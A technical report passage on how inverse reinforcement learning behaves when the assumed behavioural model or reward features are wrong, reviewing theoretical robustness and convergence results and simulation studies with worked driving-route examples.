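The trade-offs implied by the fitted weights are also unreliable. Suppose every route has a free lane and a toll lane, and the driver's weight on tolls is −1. The model recovers the toll weight correctly because tolls are unrelated to hazard. The driver would pay up to 1.386 in tolls to shorten the trip by one unit, but the weights fitted on the original map imply a limit of 0.693. The weights fitted on the map with four hazardous routes imply that someone would have to pay the driver to accept a shorter trip.

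*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that all rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment could therefore use any of these rewards, even the trivial β log π. Without an exact fit, the fitted weights can rank policies wrongly even in that environment. On the map with four hazardous routes, always taking the long route scores higher than always taking the clean short one under the fitted weight, but lower under the driver's own reward.

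### Exact fit with the wrong reward

The most pessimistic results in this area concern a different failure, in which the model fits the behaviour perfectly and the reward is still wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the one that actually describes the demonstrator. They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

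1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. The functions f and g are different.

The first condition is the most important. It requires that if the demonstrator has reward R₂ and acts according to g, and the analyst finds a reward R₁ that explains the behaviour under f, then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

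Under the stricter standard, the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong temperature. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, or moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. Only the rescaling can change the soft-optimal policy. So the model is robust to a demonstrator only if the demonstrator acts as if soft-optimal for a rescaled version of the true reward, which is the same as having a different temperature.

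The fitted reward can contain a preference that the demonstrator doesn't have. In the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a road at first, a driver who values each branch by its best continuation takes the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The causal entropy model can fit these choices perfectly, but only with a reward that makes the lone route better than each of the others by log 2.

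Skalse and Abate call this driver Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the log odds of each action are proportional to its value assuming optimal play afterwards. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality is in a somewhat better position, because under the looser standard that model is robust to any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often. A model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error, and Skalse and Abate place the causal entropy model between the two.

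The third condition requires that some reward reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly, so these theorems do not cover a demonstrator whom no reward fits, which is the main subject of this report. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that they keep the condition because they wanted results that hold for any algorithm, and without an exact fit, what the learner returns depends on the algorithm.

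With unrestricted rewards, the condition rules out few demonstrators, because the causal entropy model can produce every Markov policy with full support. For demonstrators who never take some actions, Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to assign those actions a small probability, so they think the condition could usually be dropped. When the reward uses only a few features, the condition rules out almost every demonstrator. The three-route driver fails it whenever the map has a hazardous route.

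For the estimators studied here, the projection theorem identifies the weights they return when no reward in the class fits, so an analyst can measure the error directly. The 2024 paper uses a distance that is 0 if two rewards order policies identically, 1 if they order them oppositely, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. To compute it, one removes differences that do not affect the ordering, scales both rewards to length 1 and halves the distance between them. If the driver's reward on the original map is −1.386 per unit of length and −5 for hazard, its distance from the fitted reward is 0.79. This is slightly more than for unrelated rewards, so the fitted reward is closer to the opposite of the driver's reward than to the reward itself. The fitted reward treats the hazardous route as one of the two best, although it is by far the worst for the driver.

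### How small errors become large ones

Requiring exactly the same ordering of policies is strict. The 2024 paper instead allows a distance of up to ε between the true and inferred rewards, but its results are still discouraging.

A small change in the observed policy can cause a large change in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a model keeps the reward error below ε under every small perturbation of the policy if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce clearly different policies. They also prove that no continuous model has this property for any ε below 1 when the reward class is unrestricted. For example, length weights of −0.01 and +0.01 are exactly opposite rewards, but on a map with one short route and one long route, they give the long route nearly the same probability, 49.75% and 50.25%.

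Requiring every reward to have some minimum size does not rule out such weak rewards if the class contains every reward of a given size, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding enough potential shaping to a tiny reward brings it up to the required size without changing the behaviour. A minimum size would work for a class with only length as a feature, because that class cannot express the shaping, but it would also amount to assuming that the driver cares about length.

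The other results concern the transition probabilities and the discount factor, by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If the analyst has either of them even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.95 and the analyst assumes 0.96. The analyst's reward function might give -1,000 for entering a district and +1,041.67 one step later. At 0.96 these cancel, so they have no effect on the fit. At the driver's own discount factor they amount to a penalty of 10.4. Scaling both numbers up would increase the penalty without limit and still not affect the fit.

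These failures can occur for any true reward. According to the longer 2024 paper, there is always another reward that fits the behaviour equally well but becomes badly wrong once the transitions or the discount factor change. Assumptions about the true reward therefore help only if the analyst also restricts the rewards that the algorithm may return.

Using linear rewards with few features is a restriction of this kind, and some of the negative results may not hold under it. For instance, the theorem on transitions relies on moving reward between next states, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. A model with length as its only feature cannot represent the charge and refund either. Skalse and Abate caution that a particular model may still be fragile within the smaller class, and that the restriction helps only if the true reward belongs to that class.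 If length is the only feature, the true reward of a driver who cares about hazard does not. Restricting the class therefore removes the error that comes from rewards that produce the same behaviour, but it can introduce error from lack of fit.

Skalse and Abate also observe that changing the starting states is harmless, because two rewards that order policies identically still do so wherever the agent starts. This result applies only to rewards that are already equivalent, so it does not cover the driver with a home and an office, whose fitted weight depends on where the recorded trips began.

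### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first show a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true weights are far from the fitted ones. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this adversarial and unlikely in practice, which seems fair, since a person who favours one precise steering angle would normally favour nearby angles too.

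Hong and colleagues' positive result bounds the expected squared error in the weights by 2/c times the KL divergence from the true human policy to the assumed one. The divergence is evaluated at the true weights and averaged over the states that the human visits. The theorem assumes that the best-fitting weights are unique and that, for every state and action, the log probability of the action has curvature of at least c as the weights change. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases. It is at most proportional to the human's error about the transitions when the human misjudges them, and to the difference in discount factors when the human's differs from the assumed one.

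This is consistent with the result that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The charge and refund lie in a flat direction, where the likelihood has no curvature, and Hong and colleagues assume that there are no flat directions. They therefore assume that rewards producing nearly the same behaviour must be nearly the same, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that such rewards need not be similar when the class of rewards is large.

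Skalse and Abate object that unique weights are rare in practice, that the curvature condition is opaque, and that the distance between weights is a poor measure of error. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its weights a lot without changing which policies are best, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs have almost the same weights. The curvature condition is also stricter than it looks, since it fails when the driver reaches a fork between a clean street and a hazardous one of equal length. The length weight has no effect on the predicted choice there, so the curvature is zero.

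For the feature-matching estimator, curvature of the whole loss is enough, and the KL identity gives a tighter bound. Let θ₀ be the demonstrator's true weights on the features in the model. The loss at θ₀ exceeds its minimum by β[D(P_E || P_θ₀) − D(P_E || P_∗)]. If the curvature of the loss is at least c everywhere between θ_∗ and θ₀, then

‖θ_∗ − θ₀‖² ≤ (2β/c) [D(P_E || P_θ₀) − D(P_E || P_∗)]

The bound of Hong and colleagues includes the first divergence but does not subtract the second, which is the misfit that no weights can remove. On the original map, the first divergence is 0.588, the second is 0.555 and c is 0.099. Subtracting the second divergence lowers the bound on the squared error from 11.9 to 0.67, and the true value is 0.48. The error in the length weight therefore comes from the small part of this driver's misfit that changing that weight can reduce.

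Hong and colleagues first tested their result in simulations. In three small grid worlds, an agent could walk to a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. They simulated people who underestimated that chance and people who gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated players who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning.

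Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad that was off to one side. As the researchers mixed more of the human policy into a model of near-perfect play, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that better models of human error lead to better inferences. They are weak evidence about missing features, because each experiment had only one unknown number (the value of the goal or the position of the pad) and the true value was always among the candidates. None of the simulated or human players cared about anything the reward left out.

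### Transfer when the environment changes

A learner may not need accurate weights if it only has to perform well. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a causal entropy learner whose environment has different transition probabilities from the demonstrator's. It bounds the resulting performance loss in terms of the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and proposes a variant of the algorithm that is less sensitive to the difference.

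A mismatch can distort the fitted weights more than it reduces performance. Take the driver at the level crossing, whose weight on time saved is 2.77, and suppose the learner's crossing is open 60% of the time instead of half. To match the driver's average saving of four minutes, the learner takes the shortcut on only 67% of trips, and its fitted weight is 1.16. With the true weight, it would take the shortcut on 84% of trips and save about five minutes. The mismatch therefore reduces the learner's average saving by about one minute a trip and its fitted weight by more than half.

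Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for rewards that work under transitions the learner has never seen. Their learner chooses the environments in which to watch the expert. It tries each available environment in turn, then picks the ones that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. This helps because a direction that is flat in one environment may be curved in another. The bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions that were flat in every environment observed, and more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

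Their simulations with randomly generated environments measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments were all about equally different from one another, the loss was 0.03 for a reward learned by active selection, 0.18 for a reward learned in a single environment, and 0.15 for a policy that copied the expert's behaviour in a single environment. So a reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than imitation, even though the simulated expert was exactly soft-optimal and the features could express every reward on states and actions.

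Their main theorems assume such an expert, but an appendix relaxes the assumption. The expert may instead follow a different reward, provided that it is close to the true one and the same reward explains the behaviour in every available environment. The extra loss when the learned reward is transferred is then at most proportional to the expert's own shortfall under the true reward, and more data cannot remove the remaining bias. A wrong temperature is one example, because it only rescales the reward. The expert's shortfall then grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature.

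"Close" here means within a distance of 1/R, where R is the inverse temperature times the largest feature length times H(H + 1), for trajectories of H steps. With the settings that Villin and colleagues used in their experiments, R is 202,000. If the identifiable part of the true weights has length 1, the guarantee covers relative errors in the inverse temperature of only up to about 0.0005%. The method may well work far outside that range, because such constants are usually conservative, but the simulations didn't test this because they included no misspecified experts.

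The requirement that one reward explain the behaviour everywhere is probably harder to meet in practice than the curvature condition. Unlike the curvature condition, it fails when a feature is missing. With length as the only feature, the three-route driver needs a weight of −1.386 on one map and +0.223 on another. If the analyst adds a count of hazardous stretches, a length weight of −1.386 and a large enough penalty on hazard fit the driver as closely as desired on every map. An analyst with recordings from several maps can therefore detect that a feature is missing, even when the model fits the average length perfectly on each map separately.

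## Estimation error from finite data when the model is wrong

Feature matching on n recorded trajectories gives a policy with trajectory distribution P̂. By the Pythagorean identity, its divergence from the demonstrator, D(P_E || P̂), is the sum of the misfit, D(P_E || P_∗), and the estimation error, D(P_∗ || P̂). As n grows, the estimation error shrinks towards zero but the misfit stays the same.

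Suppose three roads have feature values 1, 2 and 3, and a driver takes the first on half of trips and the third on the other half. The average feature value is 2, so with β = 1 the projection policy has weight 0 and takes each road a third of the time. The misfit is log 1.5 = 0.405 nats. The average estimation error is about 0.75/n, or 0.0075 nats after 100 trips. Misfit then makes up about 98% of the expected divergence, so recording more trips would reduce the divergence very little.

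### The rate of convergence

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a convergence rate for the feature-matching estimator that holds even when no reward in the class fits the demonstrator. They assume independent trajectories, bounded features, weights with bounded norm and no flat directions. The analyst must also know the transition probabilities, because the loss depends on them. Unlike some earlier results on recovering the weights, theirs does not require the demonstrator to visit every state.

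Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's total features on one trajectory, and let C be the Hessian of the loss at θ_∗. The rate depends on the effective dimension, d_∗ = trace(ΣC⁻¹), which compares the noise in the observed features with the curvature that pins down the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once n is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

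(θ̂ − θ_∗)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ_∗) ≤ constant × [d_∗ log(1/δ) / n + a term that shrinks like 1/n²]

The excess KL divergence, D(P_E || P̂) − D(P_E || P_∗), has a bound of the same form, divided by β. Errors in the weights add little to the left-hand side if they barely affect behaviour. Because the left-hand side is a squared error, halving the error in the weights takes about four times as many trips.

Because the loss on finite recordings differs from L only by a linear term, the error in the weights is roughly proportional to the error in the average features, provided the curvature doesn't fall close to zero between θ_∗ and θ̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it doesn't, because the curvature changes by at most a factor exponential in the distance between the two. The excess loss is at most the product of the weight error and the feature error, which each shrink like 1/√n, so it shrinks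 at least as fast as 1/n. Earlier analyses gave only 1/√n.

In the main theorem, the unspecified constant also multiplies the misfit, so on its own the theorem would allow a total divergence several times larger than the misfit. A second version of the theorem removes this possibility:

D(P_E || P̂) ≤ min_θ D(P_E || P_θ) + estimation term

In this version, which also holds for every n, the misfit has a coefficient of exactly 1, but the estimation term grows with the range of weights the analyst allows. For the three roads, with features recentred to −1, 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1, the estimation term after 1,000 trips is 0.093 nats at 95% confidence. The large-sample approximation gives 0.003, so the theorem is more useful for judging how the error shrinks than for estimating its size.

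Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound for demonstrators that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. Every estimator of d weights has a squared error of at least order βd/n for some such demonstrator near any given one. This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, only when transitions are deterministic, because d_∗ then equals βd. They have no matching result for misspecified demonstrators.

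Misspecification can raise or lower d_∗, so a wrong model can have more or less estimation error than a correct one. On the three roads, the feature has variance 1 under the driver and 2/3 under the projection policy, so d_∗ is 1.5 instead of 1. A driver who takes the roads with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the same projection policy but a feature variance of 0.2, so d_∗ is 0.3.

Adding features usually reduces the misfit but increases the estimation error. For example, suppose a driver chooses the three roads with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. With one feature, the misfit is 0.0025 nats and the average estimation error after n trips is about 0.525/n. A second feature that marks the middle road removes the misfit but raises the estimation error to about 1/n, so it improves the expected fit only after about 190 trips.

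Expected returns converge more slowly than the KL divergence. For a reward linear in the features, the error in the fitted policy's return is proportional to the error in the average features. It therefore shrinks like 1/√n. If the original three-route driver loses 5 units of reward per unit of length, the standard error of the return after 100 trips is 0.2. More trips reduce this error but not the misfit of 0.555 nats.

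### Standard errors

In large samples, θ̂ − θ_∗ is approximately C⁻¹(φ̂ − φ(π_E)). Its covariance is therefore

C⁻¹ Σ C⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because Σ sits between two copies of C⁻¹. The ordinary formula is βC⁻¹/n, which assumes Σ = βC. This holds when the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, but can fail otherwise. For the driver who avoids the middle road, the sandwich formula gives a variance of 2.25/n and the ordinary formula gives 1.5/n, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain θ_∗ only about 89% of the time. For the driver who prefers the middle road, the true variance is 0.45/n, so the ordinary interval is much too wide.

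Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimator of a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, but that the standard tests are invalid. White gave valid replacements and several tests for misspecification based on the information matrix, which measures the curvature of the log likelihood. Given enough trips, comparing the ordinary and sandwich variances would reveal the misfit on the three roads, but not the misfit of the original three-route driver. That driver's routes have only two possible lengths, so matching the mean also matches the variance, and the two formulas agree.

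Both matrices are easy to estimate. The general method, described in a manual from the statistical software company Estima, is to average the second derivatives and the squared gradients at the fitted parameters. For feature matching, the analyst can compute C directly from the fitted model and estimate Σ with the sample covariance of the features.

The formula still assumes that the trajectories are independent, which is doubtful when a few people supply many trips each. Suppose an analyst records 100 trips by each of 10 drivers, and each driver is drawn at random from the two types described earlier. One type turns left 90% of the time at each of two junctions, and the other 10%. Treating the 1,000 trips as independent understates the standard error of the average number of left turns by a factor of about nine. The analyst can avoid this by averaging each driver's trips and calculating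 the standard error from the variation among those 10 averages.

A correct standard error also measures only the uncertainty about θ_∗. In a simulation on the software company Stata's blog, tests based on a misspecified model rejected the true effect every time, with or without robust standard errors. The same would happen in a test of the three-route driver's length weight, which is truly −1.386 but has a pseudo-true value of −0.693. After 10,000 trips the standard error is 0.025, so a valid confidence interval for θ_∗ almost certainly excludes the true weight.

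### Luck in the recorded outcomes

The feature-matching and likelihood estimators have the same limit, but they can differ widely on finite data when transitions are random. In the earlier example, a driver chooses between a main road and a shortcut over a level crossing that is open half the time. In 10 recorded trips, the driver takes the shortcut 8 times and finds the crossing open on 5 of those 8.

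The average time saved is 0.5, in units of ten minutes. A policy can reach that average only by taking the shortcut every time, so the feature-matching weight diverges to infinity and the fitted policy never uses the main road. The likelihood estimator uses only the choices, given what the driver knew, and returns a shortcut rate of 80%. The table shows the results for the same choices but different luck.

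| Open crossings in 8 shortcut trips | Feature-matching weight | Feature-matching shortcut rate | Likelihood weight | Likelihood shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.40 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 0.80 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| 5 | ∞ | 1.00 | 2.77 | 0.80 |

With only 2 open crossings, the driver appears to dislike saving time. With 6 or more, no policy can match the average, and the loss has no lower bound. If a driver takes the shortcut 80% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 10 trips will send the feature-matching weight to plus infinity. The likelihood weight diverges only if all 10 trips use the same road, which happens 11% of the time. With 100 trips, the 37% chance for feature matching falls to about 3%.

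In large samples, the estimated weight has a variance of 150/n with feature matching and 25/n with the likelihood estimator. Feature matching has an effective dimension of 6 here, even though there is only one weight and the model is correct, because the crossing adds 5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a well-specified demonstrator, random transitions can increase the effective dimension of feature matching but never reduce it, while the effective dimension of the likelihood estimator stays equal to the number of weights.

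The advantage of feature matching is that its loss is always convex, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck at a poor solution. With random transitions, the likelihood loss is generally not convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the agent first chooses between an action that always leads to state y and one that leads to x or y with equal probability. It then chooses between an action worth nothing and one worth θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y. The data are a single trajectory in which the agent takes the random action, lands in y and takes the action worth θ_y. The negative log likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex loss.

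In the crossing problem, an analyst could avoid the trade-off by using the expected time saved on the chosen road instead of the time actually saved. This is harder when the agent acts again after a random event, because the expected features then depend on θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any estimator is both statistically optimal and tractable with random transitions. The population likelihood loss is convex, so irregularities in the finite-sample loss should matter less with more recordings. For small problems with unpredictable outcomes, the likelihood estimator, run from several starting points, is probably the better choice.

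### Matching the features approximately

Regularisation means allowing a tolerance on the feature expectations or, equivalently, penalising large weights. *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) gives a general account of it and derives performance guarantees for several common penalties.

Suppose the analyst adds a penalty of α|θ| to the loss for a single weight θ. The penalty's slope is never steeper than α, so at the minimum the model's feature expectation must be within α of the observed average. The fitted policy has the highest causal entropy of all policies that meet this bound. With a penalty of ½αθ², the mismatch is instead α times the size of the weight, so the model can miss the average by more when matching it would need a large weight.

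In the crossing data with 5 open crossings, the standard error of the average is 0.158. Using that as the tolerance gives a weight of 1.54 and a shortcut rate of 68%. A squared penalty with α = 0.05 gives a weight of about 2.4 and a rate of about 76%. Both rates are closer to the driver's 80% than the 100% from exact matching.

The tolerance should shrink as the number of recordings n grows. If the analyst kept it at 0.158, the weight would converge to zero, because tossing a coin between the roads saves 0.25 on average and the driver saves 0.40, a difference of 0.15 that falls within the tolerance. A tolerance proportional to 1/√n shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error and leaves the limit unchanged.

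The need for regularisation grows with the number of features. If each turn has its own feature, a turn missing from the recordings has an observed average of zero, and exact matching sends its weight to minus infinity, so the model rules out the turn because the sample is small. In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation and Modeling Geographic Distributions of Species*, Dudík (2007) likewise warns that maximum entropy estimates tend to overfit small datasets and discusses relaxed constraints as a remedy. Relaxing the constraints doesn't help with misfit, however. On the three roads, the middle road has a probability of at least a third in the limit at every tolerance, although the driver never takes it.

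### When KL divergence is a poor yardstick

KL divergence heavily penalises a model that nearly excludes something the demonstrator does, even rarely. Suppose a driver has three routes to work. The first saves 1 minute, the second saves none, and the third, a detour past a school, adds 20 minutes. The driver takes them on 90%, 9% and 1% of trips. Minutes saved is the only feature and β = 1. The average saving is 0.7 minutes, so the projection policy has a weight of 0.85 and takes the fastest route on only 70% of trips. A weight of 2.3 would give 91%, 9% and almost no detours, which looks like a much better forecast.

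The KL divergence is still 0.25 at the first weight and 0.43 at the second. The first model gives the detour a probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the second about 10⁻²¹. Both are effectively zero for most purposes, but KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability, so the difference between them outweighs the error on the other 99% of trips.

The squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², is less sensitive to such differences. It lies between 0 and 2, and a small value guarantees similar expected returns under every reward with a bounded total. It is 0.084 for the projection policy and 0.010 for the model with weight 2.3. If the total reward for a trip can be anything between 0 and 1, the projection policy's expected return can differ from the driver's by as much as 0.21, and the other model's by as much as 0.01.

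Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how well log-loss imitation does by this measure when no policy in the class fits. Log-loss imitation is maximum likelihood over a class of policies, so it includes the likelihood estimator. They assume that the demonstrator never takes an action with more than W times the probability the model gives it. Over T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance from the fitted policy to the demonstrator is at most a constant times

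(T log W / δ) × (squared Hellinger distance of the best policy in the class) + terms that shrink like 1/n

The factor of T log W can persist even with unlimited data. The following example adapts the construction that Rohatgi and colleagues use to prove this. Suppose a driver makes ten turns per trip, all right in snow and all left otherwise. It snows on 0.1% of trips and rains on 4.6%. Model A is perfect except in snow, where it gives each right turn a probability of 1%. Model B is perfect except in rain, where it makes the first turn right 20% of the time. Model A produces a wrong trip 0.1% of the time and model B 0.9% of the time. But model A's KL divergence is 0.046 and model B's is 0.010, so log loss selects model B.

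This does not conflict with the coefficient of 1 in the bound from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. That bound uses KL divergence to measure both the fitted model and the best model, and Model B is the right choice by that measure. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the smallest KL divergence in a class can be infinite even when the smallest Hellinger distance is arbitrarily close to zero.

The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, avoids this problem in principle. It compares each pair of candidate policies through a bounded function of their likelihood ratio on whole trajectories, so one nearly impossible trajectory cannot dominate the comparison. The estimated policy's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is at most a constant times the smallest such distance in the class, plus an error that shrinks like 1/n, whatever T and W are. However,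 finding the estimate means solving a min-max problem, which is impractical for most large classes.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove limits on repairs that need less computation. Any method that fits a policy by adding up separate losses for each step must, in the worst case, have a factor that grows in proportion to T. In their example the best policy's squared error is only 2⁻ᵀ, so the result may matter little for long trajectories in practice. They also show that, under a cryptographic hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can greatly reduce the factor for a standard class of log-linear sequence models. These are worst-case results for policy classes, and the factor may be much smaller for a particular set of reward features.

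Rohatgi and colleagues also caution that measuring misfit by such divergences may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure, such as being linear in features. For example, in the school detour, the projection policy saves 0.7 minutes per trip, the same as the driver, while the model with weight 2.3 saves 0.91. The projection policy is therefore better for estimating the average saving, but the model with weight 2.3 is better for predicting the driver's route on an ordinary day.

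## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the demonstrator's reward and knows the demonstrator's policy, so they can calculate quantities that they could not calculate from recordings of people. These include the return that a fitted policy earns under the true reward, the error in the fitted weights, and the misfit D(P_E || P_∗). Most experiments report only one of these, or how well the fitted model predicts actions. Several also test a planner that maximises the fitted reward, but this planner can behave very differently from the projection policy.

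### Hovering a helicopter

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal entropy model on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. From these flights, they learned one cost function with the causal entropy model and another with maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the demonstrations better than every alternative by a margin. They computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function and measured its true cost.

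The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues say this is because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The controller from the causal entropy model did better than the demonstrations, although the paper gives the costs only as a graph.

A one-step example shows why the causal entropy model avoids this problem. Suppose a helicopter has drifted 1 metre from its hover point, and a control u moves it by u metres. The true cost is the square of the remaining distance, (1 + u)², plus u². The demonstrator does nothing half the time and corrects the full metre otherwise, so its cost is always 1, and the two squares each average 0.5. No single value of u gives both averages. The causal entropy model matches them with a normal distribution for u that has mean −0.5 and variance 0.25. Its expected cost is also 1, because the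 expected cost is the sum of the two matched averages. But the optimal control under the fitted cost is the mean, u = −0.5, which has a true cost of only 0.5.

The same argument works over many steps, where the fitted policy is again a controller plus noise. The noise doesn't change the average path but adds to the squared deviations around it, so the controller without the noise has a cost no higher than that of the demonstrations.

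The improvement comes only from removing noise. If the demonstrator's corrections average 0.9 metres, the derived controller always corrects by 0.9 metres, which has a cost of 0.82, even though a correction of 0.5 metres would have a cost of 0.5.

It is also unclear whether this experiment involved any misfit. The causal entropy model predicts normally distributed noise of a particular shape around an optimal controller, and the paper does not specify the noise it used. The experiment shows that the method can handle suboptimal demonstrations, which is easier than handling demonstrations that no reward fits.

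### Predicting pursuers and mechanics

The 2010 paper also includes a prediction task in which three agents chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempted moves succeed with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent has a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a cell with each of the others. To generate imperfect behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues drew a planning horizon at random and sampled an action from the optimal policy for that horizon. A soft-optimal policy cannot reproduce this behaviour exactly, because it gives some probability to actions that are not optimal for any horizon.

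They compared the causal entropy model with one that sums over future states as the 2008 path model does. For six settings of the game, they trained both models on five sequences of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal entropy model consistently had the lower log loss per action.

This tests predictive fit. The difference between the losses estimates the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the demonstrator, but it doesn't show how large either divergence is. The projection theorem doesn't cover the joint fit, because the procedure estimates each agent's policy in turn while holding the others fixed, and it may converge to a suboptimal solution.

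In another task, a simulated mechanic tests and repairs parts until a car starts. The features are the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The mechanic adds normally distributed noise to the value of each action and takes the one with the highest total. The causal entropy model predicted the mechanic's choices better than a model based on past frequencies, even when trained on a tenth of the data. Its error rate quickly fell to the minimum that the mechanic's randomness allows.

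This suggests that the misfit was small, although an error rate only tests which action the model assigns the highest probability. A small misfit would not be surprising, because when there are two options, normally distributed noise produces choice probabilities that the model's logistic curve, suitably scaled, can match to within about 0.01.

### Rewards that depend on combinations of features

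In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) tested rewards outside the linear class. They compared linear maximum entropy estimation with a version in which a neural network computes the reward from the same features. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for the true reward, except that 30% of its actions were random.

The Objectworld environment is a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward is positive in cells near both colour 1 and colour 2, negative in cells near colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. If the two nonzero values are +1 and −1, being near colour 2 adds 2 to the reward when colour 1 is also near and nothing otherwise. A reward that is linear in two indicators, one for nearness to each colour, must add the same amount for colour 2 in both cases, so it cannot fit the true reward.

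In the other environment, Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. For randomly coloured blocks, the best linear approximation explains only about 5% of the variance in this reward. The approximation falls steadily as the number of blue cells rises, so it ranks an all-red block, whose true reward is zero, above a block with four blue cells, the only kind whose true reward is positive.

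Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the expected value difference, which is how much less true reward the optimal policy for the learned reward is expected to earn than the optimal policy for the true reward. The linear model did badly in both environments. The neural network did about as well as the best existing method in Objectworld once it had enough demonstrations, and better than the existing methods in Binaryworld.

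The random actions affected both learners, so the gap between them mostly reflects the restriction to linear rewards. But the scores measure planners that maximise the learned reward, so they do not show how well the linear model's projection policy would have performed or whether it matched the demonstrator's features. The experiment is good evidence that planning with pseudo-true weights can fail, but it provides little evidence about the policy to which the estimator converges.

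### A reward that changes over time

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, gave a maximum entropy learner the right features but required it to fit constant weights. Their demonstrator moves around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps. Its reward places weights on a home cell and a water cell, and both weights drift at random. The demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal for this changing reward at every step.

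A two-step example shows what is lost when the reward can't vary between steps. Suppose an agent goes to the water with probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and otherwise goes home, so it averages one visit to the water. With the number of visits as the only feature, the fitted weight is zero and the projection policy chooses each option with probability 0.5 at both steps. If a visit is worth 2.20 at the first step and −2.20 at the second, and going home is worth nothing, the agent earns 1.76 on average and the projection policy earns 0. The average number of visits matches exactly, but the misfit is 0.74 nats. Using a separate feature for each step would remove this misfit.

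Shehab and colleagues tested the learned rewards in two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells where every action fails 80% of the time. They computed the optimal policy for each learned reward and measured the log likelihood that policy assigned to trajectories from the true optimal policy. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
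|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
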